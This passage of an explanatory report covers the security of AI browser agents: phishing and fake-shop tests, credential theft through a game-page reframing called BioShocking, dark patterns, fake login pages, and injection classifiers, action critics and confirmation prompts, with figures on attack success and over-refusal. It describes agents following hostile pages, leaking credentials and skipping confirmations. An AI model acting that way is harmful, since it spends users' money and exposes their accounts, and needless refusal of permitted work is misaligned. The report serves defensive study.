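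Even a perfectly timed handover can put the user in front of a fake page. In Guardio's phishing test, Comet received an email that claimed to come from someone at the bank Wells Fargo. It marked the email as a task, opened the link, and treated the fake login page behind it as genuine. It then prompted the user to enter the login details and helped fill in the form. (iTnews reported that Comet filled in the credentials automatically, but in Guardio's own account the user was involved.)

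The user in that test still controlled the password but had not seen the sender's address or checked the link, which were the best clues that something was wrong. Takeover mode has the same weakness. It can keep a card number from the model, but not from a fake shop that the user trusts because the agent chose it.

### Stored passwords in Chrome

Chrome goes further for passwords. Once the user confirms, Google Password Manager signs in without giving the model the password or making the user type it. In a description quoted on its community forum, 1Password says its browser extension similarly fills in credentials for an agent once a person has authorised it.

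This approach works better for passwords than for cards. A password belongs to one site, so a password manager can check the site's address and withhold the Walmart password from a fake Walmart site. A card is supposed to work at any shop, including one the user has never visited, so card autofill has no correct address to check against. In Guardio's test, it filled in the card details at a newly created shop.

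Parker does not describe an equivalent rule for saved cards. Payments depend on the agent trying to pause, then either asking for permission or letting the user complete the step.

Hiding a password also doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in. Once the user approves the sign-in, the agent can work inside the account, and if the shop has a card on file, placing an order may take only a few more clicks. The agent never learns the password or the card number, but it can still spend the user's money if it fails to pause before ordering.

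People can also bypass the design by giving the agent a password themselves. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) reports that the bank has asked customers not to give their passwords to AI agents. A password in the chat poses the same problem as a card number, because the agent can type it anywhere.

### Payment tokens

A payment token is a substitute for a card number. The payment company issues it and keeps the link to the real card, so the shop and the agent never need the number. The company can also restrict a token, for instance to one merchant or a maximum amount. A thief who copies a token limited to $40 at one bookshop cannot use it to buy a television somewhere else. The payment company's systems enforce the restriction, so text on a web page cannot override it.

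Payment companies are adapting this technology for agents. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* advises shops that want agents as customers to choose a payment provider that supports stored credentials and delegated authorisation, which lets a customer approve a payment that an agent will make. PayPal uses tokenised logins and passkeys, which replace passwords, for purchases inside Perplexity's chat. According to PaymentsJournal's *PayPal and Venmo Users Can Access Perplexity’s Anticipated AI Browser*, Visa and Mastercard have platforms on which agents can pay autonomously.

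Forrester describes another way to keep the user's card details from the shop. The AI company pays the shop with a commercial card issued to it by a payments company, though the user presumably still has to pay the AI company.

With Google's checkout service, the user confirms a total and the service completes the purchase later. According to Google's help page, the purchase goes through only if the final price is no higher than that total. This prevents a misleading page from raising the price after the user has agreed to it.

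A price limit does not ensure that the shop will send the right product, or any product. A buyer who pays a fake shop $200 for a watch can stay within the limit and still lose the money. If the wrong item arrives, Google tells users to contact the merchant, which is reasonable advice when the merchant is honest and has made a mistake.

Limiting a token to one merchant helps most when the user, not the agent, picks the merchant. Christopher Miller, an analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research, described to PaymentsJournal a future in which agents choose both the merchant and the form of payment. If an agent chooses a dishonest shop because of something it read on a page, and the payment company issues a token for that shop, the token will work as designed. The restriction prevents the shop from passing the token to someone else, but the shop still receives the first payment.

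Under PayPal's arrangement with Perplexity, the option to buy in the chat appears only for participating merchants, so a fake shop would first have to become one. But the agent can't use this method at the many shops that have not joined, and users who want to buy from those shops may go back to saved cards.

Tokens also do not determine who pays for a mistake. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) covers Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the information presented to each party in a transaction. These records can help settle a dispute about what the agent or the shop was shown, but Fortune points out that the protocol does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

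A coalition of global banks has warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The coalition also fears that the technology will outpace consumer protections. Banks have a stake in the matter because they often have to deal with disputed card payments.

Shops have a commercial reason to make buying easy for agents. Stripe warns them that agents may abandon checkouts with several steps, captchas or compulsory accounts and go to a competitor. But these obstacles are also points where an agent might have to stop and involve the user, so removing them gives users fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

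## Refusals trained into the model

OpenAI's ban on stock trades in Operator was a model-level refusal, and Comet's reluctance to pay in online shops probably was too. Such a limit exists only as a tendency in the model's behaviour, which developers create with a written policy, training examples, standing instructions and, more recently, training against automated attacks.

### How developers produce a refusal

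For Operator, OpenAI first listed the goals that users might give the agent and the steps it might take to reach them, then graded each by how much harm it could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm. Buying the wrong shoes is a nuisance, so the policy allows the agent to buy shoes if the user confirms. OpenAI considered stock trades too risky for the agent to help with at all.

The model then has to learn the policy. In supervised learning, developers show it examples of requests paired with the response they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outcomes they prefer. OpenAI used both methods to build Operator and trained it to refuse certain harmful tasks, but its description of the methods is mostly about reading screens and recovering from errors.

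OpenAI had outside testers from twenty countries try to get around Operator's safeguards, and it added protections based on what they found. The testers had to avoid causing real harm and sometimes worked on mock websites, so OpenAI warned that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

Vendors can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's request. This is much quicker than retraining. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than with no system prompt, and it reports a similar benefit for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the model receives these instructions in the same stream of tokens as the text of a web page, so a persuasive page can still compete with them.

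### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to find injections faster than human testers can. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacker uses the resulting record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection. After several rounds, the attacker chooses a final version. Reinforcement learning then makes successful strategies more likely in future attempts.

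The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. Some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on these attacks, focusing on those that still succeed, so the agent learns to ignore the injection and continue with the user's task. The December update gave Atlas users a model trained this way. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context.

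This training probably makes known kinds of attack harder, but OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after it, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. The agent also learns only from attacks that people or the automated attacker have found.

### What refusal rates measure

Operator's 94 percent refusal rate from January 2025 measures recall, the share of forbidden test tasks that the model refused.

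In July, OpenAI published how often three of its agents refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The original Operator, built on the GPT-4o model, refused 92 percent of them, and a later version built on the o3 model refused 98 percent. ChatGPT agent, the newest of the three, refused only 89 percent.

OpenAI lists these figures without explaining the drop or giving the number of tasks. A gap this size could plausibly be chance with about 50 tasks, but almost certainly not with several hundred. ChatGPT agent did better on other forbidden requests, refusing 97 percent of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling and 98.5 percent of tasks that invaded someone's privacy.

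The July tests measure how the model responds when the user asks for something forbidden. A request to transfer $5,000 to another account leaves little doubt about the action. OpenAI tested hostile pages separately, and the model resisted 67 percent of attacks in the hardest of those tests.

A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing too much. One that refused every request would have perfect recall but be useless. OpenAI deliberately made Operator cautious at launch. On the company's standard test for needless refusals, Operator avoided them in 55 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o.

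In the summaries of more recent safety documents, both companies compare new models with older ones:

- OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals, and improvements in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request.
- Anthropic writes that Opus 5 performed as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across its safety tests for agents. The largest gains were in resistance to prompt injection, including during browser use.
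- Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

These comparisons show whether refusals got better or worse, but not how often they fail. A model that is "comparable" to its predecessor might refuse 99 percent of forbidden tasks or 89 percent. Even exact figures may not be comparable across system cards, because vendors revise their tests. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions.

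### Why reframing works on a trained refusal

For a model-level refusal to work, the model must recognise an action as forbidden and then decline it. If the model declines only what it recognises, the chance that the limit holds is

P(holds) = P(recognises) × P(declines, given that it recognises)

Published refusal rates mostly reflect how often a model declines a forbidden action once it recognises it, because the test requests make the action easy to recognise. Suppose a model declines 98 percent of the forbidden transfers it recognises, but a hostile page disguises half of all forbidden transfers so that the model doesn't recognise them. The limit then holds only 49 percent of the time.

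A page can have this effect because it contains most of the evidence about what an action will do. A button marked "Continue" may place an order or just open the next screen, and the agent usually has to work out which from the surrounding text, so it can't distrust everything on the page. It also can't assume that every claim that an action is only a test is false, because developers do test checkouts with dummy cards and may want an agent to help.

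Users can often recognize the deception because they know things the agent may not, such as that they have no account with a particular company. A vague request makes this worse because more actions can seem to be part of the task. OpenAI therefore advises users not to ask an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

The University of Washington warns that an agent that resists an instruction on a page may still keep it in memory and follow it later, when the record of where the instruction came from may have been lost.

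### BioShocking

In June 2026, LayerX disclosed its test with a game page and named the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose main character accepts a false reality. The researchers asked six products to play the game on the page. All six copied login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in and passed them to the attacker in the test. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had prepared.

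The restriction that failed was a model-level refusal. LayerX says that models should normally refuse to leak credentials, and it concludes that the game led these agents to treat the theft as having no real consequences. This explanation is plausible, but LayerX did not report testing the same request without the game, so its test cannot show how much the game mattered. It also did not report how many times it tried each product.

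LayerX had told the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It recorded these outcomes:

| Product | Vendor | Date of LayerX's report | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | Fellou | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | October 30, 2025 | No response |
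| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | October 30, 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Anthropic | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

None of the vendors appears to have published its own account. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, wrote that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the vendors, but the article included no replies from them. The Hacker News (2026) also relied on LayerX for the vendors' responses.

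LayerX describes neither OpenAI's fix nor Anthropic's failed patch, so both are hard to assess. OpenAI may have retrained the model, changed its instructions or added a filter. Retraining might also have protected Atlas against other fictional settings, but a filter for this particular game probably would not have. Atlas has since closed, so outsiders can no longer test the fix.

LayerX recommends that agents notice text on a page that says the normal rules do not apply. This might help against an obvious fiction, but a page can also mislead an agent with text that seems ordinary.

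### Dark patterns

Dark patterns are interface designs that lead people into choices they did not mean to make. For example, a shop might add a warranty to a customer's cart without asking. Such a design contains no commands for an AI agent, such as an instruction to ignore its rules.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built four websites (a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns they could switch on and off. They tested six agents, all using GPT-4o in the main experiments, on 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, with three runs of each.

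On average, the agents fell for the dark pattern 41 percent of the time. The rates ranged from 12 percent for Agent-E to 72 percent for Skyvern. Browser Use, which completed the most tasks without dark patterns, had a rate of 69 percent.

The more capable agents generally fell for dark patterns more often, partly because the weaker agents got stuck first. Researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which weaker agents had avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. In most of them, the agent had stalled or failed before the pattern could take effect.

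But getting stuck does not seem to explain the whole difference. Among runs in which the agent completed its task, Browser Use fell for the dark pattern about 77 percent of the time, Skyvern 72 percent and Agent-E 28 percent, as calculated from the study's figures. The comparison is rough because the agents completed different sets of tasks. Still, it fits the researchers' view that Browser Use and Skyvern prioritize getting past obstacles over avoiding deception.

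Combining dark patterns could also change an agent's behaviour. Browser Use ignored a request for a political donation when it was the only dark pattern on a news site, but clicked the donation button when three others were also active. The researchers suspect that the extra patterns disrupted its planning.

Ersoy and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the user's request. The most specific warnings named a dark pattern and explained how to avoid it. Agents given these warnings still fell for dark patterns 43 percent of the time, about a third less often than without a warning. This part of the study covered only two scenarios, but the test favored the warnings, since a vendor writing a system prompt cannot know in advance which dark pattern a page will contain.

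The study is relevant because it measures how easily a page can sway the judgement a refusal depends on. Its 41 percent figure is not a failure rate for refusals, because many of the mistakes, such as accepting all cookies, would not break a typical documented limit. The models are also now old.

### Typing credentials into a false login page

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a more serious outcome, whether agents with ordinary tasks would enter sensitive information on a fraudulent login page. The main experiment used the Browser Use agent with four models, on 80 web pages and 1,175 tasks. The agents followed the false login path in 93 percent of cases and typed in sensitive information, all of it synthetic, in 86 percent.

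By these averages, agents that started to log in went on to enter the information more than nine times in ten. A rule against disclosing credentials should have taken effect at that point, but the agents had apparently already accepted logging in as part of the task.

The four models differed mainly in how consistently they completed the login once they had begun it. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually did, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task. Only returning to the original task looks much like a decision that the login was unnecessary. As in the dark-pattern study, being good at finishing tasks made the agents easier to exploit.

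In a separate test, three agent designs using GPT-4o entered sensitive information in 79 percent of cases on average, with a range from 68 to 89 percent. In the main experiment, each of the 80 pages succeeded at least once within nine attempts against every model.

Guo and colleagues found that warnings in the task, instructions in the system prompt and supervision of the agent's actions all reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them. The experiment does not show how often commercial browsers would fail, because it tested open-source or academic agents without those products' full set of safeguards. The researchers also gave the agents the sensitive information in advance, whereas Chrome's sign-in system never gives the agent the password, so the agent cannot type it into the wrong page.

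### What trained refusals do well

Despite these weaknesses, trained refusals can handle cases that would be very hard to write into software. A developer can write code that blocks all purchases, but would struggle to block only the dangerous ones. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked Operator to order two chemicals to a home address, supposedly for research. Operator declined because the order involved regulated substances. A developer could block a list of chemicals, but users might use other names for them or order from shops the developer had never heard of.

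A model can also treat a site as suspicious when it is not yet on any blocklist. Comet did so in some of Guardio's runs on the fake Walmart shop, which Google Safe Browsing had not blocked.

Trained refusals may also stop some simple attacks, though a determined attacker could still find a better one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner credited safeguards in the models when Claude, Comet and Gemini declined a page's harmless request to fill in two boxes.

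Vendors can also strengthen refusals without taking features away, as OpenAI did when it retrained the model in Atlas.

Retraining does not always make a model safer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. ChatGPT agent was worse at refusing high-stakes financial tasks than the o3 version of Operator. Vendors therefore need to measure refusals again for every new model, even if the documented limit has not changed.

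## Classifiers and second models that check the agent

If a web page tricks an agent into attempting an action it was trained to refuse, a separate model may still block that action. Vendors use content classifiers, which screen what the agent reads, and action checks, which evaluate what it is about to do.

### Judging the page

A content classifier receives some version of the page, such as its HTML, simplified text or a screenshot. It returns a yes-or-no verdict, or a score that software compares with a threshold.

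Products respond differently when a classifier flags a possible attack. Operator paused and showed the user a warning. Chrome runs its classifier alongside the planning model and blocks actions based on content classified as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the agent. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a Perplexity system that replaces the page in the agent's input with a notice explaining the block. The notice omits details of the attack, partly so that the agent doesn't follow the attacker's instructions while describing them to the user.

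OpenAI tested Operator's injection monitor on 77 injection attempts from its testers' sessions. The monitor caught all but one (99 percent), and 90 percent of its alarms were correct. The attempt it missed was borderline, and Operator did not follow it. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, the monitor raised 46 false alarms, or about one per 300 screens.

OpenAI's monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts, but its true recall could be as low as 93 percent. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 percent within a day. Being able to update it this quickly is an advantage of a separate classifier, but 79 percent may be a better estimate of its recall on attacks that OpenAI has not yet seen.

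Perplexity's researchers have published much more about their detector. Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 web pages, some with injections, modelled on pages that a production browser agent had read. Almost all the pages had harmless features that resemble attacks, such as the hidden form fields that ordinary sites use for security, so a detector could not score well by flagging everything unusual.

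They trained a model on 11,039 of these pages and tested it on the other 3,680. It caught 84 percent of the injections, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. The researchers aimed for false alarms on 1 percent of harmless pages, but the rate on the test pages works out to nearly 2 percent based on their other figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, caught about 80 percent of the injections and took more than 20 seconds per page, while the trained detector took less than a second.

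The detector performed well on unfamiliar websites. But its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from about 0.91 to 0.79 when injections appeared in parts of a page where the training data had none.

Wording also affected accuracy, which averaged about 85 percent for explicit commands and 75 percent for disguised ones across all the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested. This suggests that detectors would struggle with task reframing, since a reframed page may contain little that reads like a command.

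### False alarms when attacks are rare

A vendor can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier then misses more attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff in a newer Perplexity detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, using 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair contained a page with an injection and the same page without it. Most of the injections came from live websites.

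On simplified text versions of the test pages, raising the detector's threshold cut false alarms from 7.4 to 0.9 percent of clean pages. It also increased the share of attacks the detector missed from about 6 to about 16 percent (calculated from the published scores).

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because most pages are harmless. If *b* is the share of pages that contain an attack, *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is the share of harmless pages it flags, then

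P(attack, given an alarm) = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose users' agents read a million pages, of which 100 contain a prompt injection. At the rates OpenAI published for Operator, the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 3,400 false alarms on the other 999,900 pages, so only about one alarm in 35 would be real.

The table applies the same assumption to other detectors. The rates for BrowseSafe-Guard and the two general-purpose models were measured on HTML pages in Chen and colleagues' test. Some of the recall figures are calculated from other published scores.

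| Detector | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms per million pages | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's monitor | 99 | 3,400 | 1 in 35 |
| BrowseSafe, 2025 | 84 | 18,000 | 1 in 200 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, 2026 | 98 | 13,500 | 1 in 140 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 40,000 | 1 in 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 143,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

The table is not a fair ranking. OpenAI counted false alarms on ordinary screens, whereas Perplexity's researchers chose harmless pages that are easy to mistake for attacks. BrowseSafe and BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage over the general-purpose models because only they were trained on pages from the same collections as their tests.

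The rate of one attack in 10,000 pages is only an assumption, but some evidence from real browsing also suggests that most alarms are false. Over about a year, a classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged roughly 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues added other pages that matched simple text patterns, removed duplicates, and had three large models vote on the remaining pages. The models confirmed injections on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, the models would have confirmed only about a tenth of its alarms. The voting models can also be wrong, and the paper doesn't give the total number of pages the agent read, so the base rate of attacks remains unknown.

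False alarms also accumulate within a task. At the rate OpenAI reported for Operator, an agent that views 50 harmless screens has about a 15 percent chance of at least one interruption, if the errors are independent. When Chen and colleagues tested an agent protected by BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector blocked 7 percent of clean pages, and the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 98 to 91 percent.

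### Google's User Alignment Critic

An action check does not have to recognise an attack. It only has to notice that the agent is about to do something the user didn't ask for. Google's version in Chrome is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. Parker describes a process that, for someone ordering a white T-shirt, would go like this:

1. The planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart.
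2. The Critic receives metadata about the proposed action, without any unfiltered content from the page.
3. The Critic compares the action with the user's goal, then approves or vetoes it.
4. If the Critic approves, Chrome carries out the action.
5. If the Critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which forms a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

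The Critic doesn't see the page, which protects it from text written to manipulate it. An attacker may get the planning model to open the user's email during a task like buying a T-shirt, but can't directly give the Critic a reason why the task requires that. The Critic should therefore be good at stopping attacks like the one Brave demonstrated on Comet.

The protection is weaker if the planning model has already accepted a false account of the task. Parker writes that the web cannot poison the Critic "directly", which leaves open an indirect route through the planning model's proposal. Google has not published a list of what the metadata contains. If it includes the planning model's explanation of an action, the false account can reach the Critic through that explanation. Without the explanation, the Critic may have too little information, because a click on "Continue" fits almost any shopping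 task.

Some harmful actions, such as Comet's purchase from Guardio's fake Walmart shop, match the user's goal exactly. To reject such a purchase, the Critic would need evidence that the shop was fake, and much of that evidence would be on the page, which the Critic cannot access.

If a misled planning model still believes the page after a veto, it may also use the feedback to propose another route to the same harmful result. Google does not say how many vetoes lead to a handover.

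Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planning model but argues that its job is simpler. That is plausible, though Google has not published figures to support it. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that the Critic "vetoes the action instantly" when someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection, but he does not report what share of bad actions it stops or what share of good ones it blocks. Google says it runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and tracks their success rate, but neither post includes the results.

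*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of what such a check can do. It tested a critic on proposed actions that people had labelled valid or invalid. The critic wrongly rejected only 1.9 percent of valid actions, but its overall F1 score was 71.4 percent, so it was far from reliable. The test covered ordinary mistakes and involved no attacker.

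### Outside tests of Chrome

No published outside test appears to test the Critic on its own. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini after Google announced the Critic, but they could not see which safeguard made Gemini decline their test page's instructions. LayerX's test with a game page would have been a useful trial of task reframing, but Gemini in Chrome was not among the six agents listed in The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

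The most worrying outside result comes from the security company Zenity Labs, which presented its findings at Black Hat in August 2026. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, Zenity found vulnerabilities in five products, including Gemini in Chrome and Atlas, whose classifiers failed. Because Zenity tested whole products, its result for Gemini suggests that Chrome's defences failed in combination, but doesn't show whether the Critic approved a harmful action or never received it for review.

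### Does a second model repeat the first one's mistake?

A content classifier reads the same hostile page as the agent, and both are often language models with similar training, so the same attacks might fool both. Chen and colleagues tested this by having 15 models look for injections and, separately, carry out a user's task on the same pages.

The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74 percent of these, the same model flagged the page when asked only to detect injections. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages.

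A second check can therefore help even when it uses the same model as the agent. An agent trying to finish a task seems to overlook warning signs that it can recognise when checking is its only task. But the models missed the injection in the other 26 percent of cases, so a second copy would have repeated the agent's mistake. The 74 percent figure may also overstate how well detection works as a safeguard, because the researchers counted even partial compliance as following an injection and had told the agents not to pause for confirmation.

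A determined attacker makes the two checks less independent by looking for a page that gets past both. Chen and colleagues measured this with an automated attacker that could revise each injection after seeing how the agent responded. The agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard screening its pages:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
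| Attacks that succeeded within 8 attempts | 79% | 60% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 64 attempts | 94% | 84% |

The detector stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded on the first attempt, but only about a tenth of those that would have succeeded within 64 attempts. Nearly all the successful attacks on the protected agent used pages the detector had classified as safe. The detector helped somewhat more when the attacker wanted to change something, such as the contents of an account, than when the attacker only wanted to influence the agent's answer. For attacks meant to change something, the success rate within 64 attempts fell from 82 to 67 percent.

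Because the Critic doesn't read the page, its errors should be more independent of the planning model's than a content classifier's are. An attacker who rewords the page can change the Critic's decision only by also changing the proposed action or its metadata. This matters most where a model approves actions in place of the user, as in Claude's automatic approval mode. But the Critic still relies on the planning model to describe the action, and both models are built with Gemini, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

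### The vendors' case for layers

Neither OpenAI nor Google presents any one of these checks as sufficient. OpenAI describes Operator's safeguards as layers that each reduce the remaining risk. In its own tests, injections still succeeded against Operator in 23 percent of 31 scenarios after training. OpenAI judged only one of those failures truly concerning, and the injection monitor caught it. That case was also covered by Operator's watch mode, which pauses the agent on certain sensitive sites when the user stops paying attention.

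Parker argues more modestly that layers make attacks difficult and costly. Chen and colleagues' results support this. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the automated attacker needed an average of 17 attempts instead of 10, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. The extra attempts would matter more against a live product, where each one gives the vendor another chance to notice the attack and update its classifier.

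Layers of defense help less when the same deception defeats several of them. A fake shop, for example, can get past both an injection classifier and an action check. A vendor therefore cannot multiply the layers' failure rates to estimate how often an attack will get past all of them.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) objects that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of attack. The paper calls even a minimal failure rate unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. That standard may be too strict for everyday use, since people accept some risk of fraud when they shop online. But it is right for a documented limit that says an agent "cannot" do something, and no classifier with a known miss rate can meet it.

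## Permissions and confirmation prompts

A classifier that misses some attacks may still be good enough if the user sees each harmful action before it happens. Vendors rely heavily on this check, but it works only if the product shows a confirmation prompt and the user reads it.

### Who decides that the user must be asked

Vendors use the word "permission" for access to a site, approval of an action, and supervision while the agent works.

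Site access is the easiest permission to enforce because the browser always has the address of the open page. Ordinary software can compare that address with a fixed list, as Chrome does before its agent opens a banking site, or with the sites a user has already approved, as the Codex extension does. No text on a hostile page can change the result. But approval for a site covers many actions. A user who lets an agent into a webmail account to find a receipt may also have let it send and delete messages.

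Action approval is narrower and harder to enforce, because the system has to detect that the next click will buy, send, delete or disclose something. Fixed code can detect a few of these actions, including file downloads, which go through the browser itself. Vendors leave much of the rest to a classifier or the agent. For example, Anthropic has Claude ask before entering "potentially sensitive information" into a page, even on a site where the user has allowed all actions. Deciding what counts as sensitive takes judgement, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether the agent or a separate check decides.

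Supervision means the user must keep watching while the agent works on a sensitive site. The product must determine whether the site is sensitive and whether the user is still there.

| Kind of permission | What the product has to recognise | What can decide to involve the user |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | The address of the page | Fixed code |
| Action approval | That a click or an entry will have a serious effect | Usually the agent or a classifier, with fixed code for a few actions |
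| Supervision | That the site is sensitive and the user has stopped watching | A site list or a classifier, plus fixed code that detects inactivity |

Some products offer no permission settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission policy covered. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Any approval requests that ChatGPT agent does make probably depend on its training and instructions.

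### Confirmation recall

OpenAI introduced confirmations mainly to catch the model's ordinary mistakes. Before adding safeguards to Operator, it gave the model 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could easily have reversed eight of them. The others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent.

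ChatGPT agent's confirmation prompts are mostly trained behaviour. In the agent's system card, OpenAI writes that it "trained ChatGPT agent to ask" before it finalises actions such as purchases and emails. The agent can still fail to ask, so OpenAI measures confirmation recall, the share of cases needing the user's approval in which the agent asked for it.

Operator averaged 92 percent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. ChatGPT agent scored 91 percent overall, but 100 percent for financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91 percent an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test.

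More recent figures are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on confirmations during computer use:

| Agent or model | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
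| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The tests may have changed between 2025 and 2026, so small differences mean little. The general score has stayed between 91 and 94 percent. If an agent asks for approval 94 percent of the time and a task includes five actions that need it, the chance that the agent skips at least one request is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 percent. This assumes the failures are independent, which they probably aren't, since the agents do much better on payments than on other actions.

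By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI was supplying the confirmation policy in the system message and training the model to follow it. Developers can adapt the policy to their own products, so two products using the same model may require confirmation at different points.

A high score on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on hostile pages, because recall is an average over the vendor's test cases and an attacker can choose a different case. An agent could ask for confirmation at every ordinary checkout and still miss a disguised purchase. ChatGPT agent had a perfect score on payments but resisted only 67 percent of attacks in OpenAI's hardest injection test.

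OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since addressed the problem somewhat more directly. It reports tests of how often agents caused harm in simulated workplace applications, with and without the confirmation policy in their instructions. Users get the version with the policy by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
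|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. It helped Astra less, partly because Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

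OpenAI calls these tests intentionally adversarial, but it attributes their difficulty to ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The tests do not specifically measure what happens when someone writes a page to deceive the agent. Even so, Astra with the policy still made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3 percent. The near-perfect payment scores came from other models and an easier test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an agent that reliably asks for confirmation at a plain checkout may not do so at a confusing one.

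### Watch mode

OpenAI uses supervision as well as confirmations. In Operator, watch mode paused the agent on certain sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode turned on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI does not explain how either product identified sensitive sites.

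Atlas also had watch mode. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote at its launch in October 2025 that Atlas would alert users to a sensitive site and pause if they moved away from the tab. When the software developer Simon Willison tried it, neither GitHub nor an online banking site seemed to trigger watch mode, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*).

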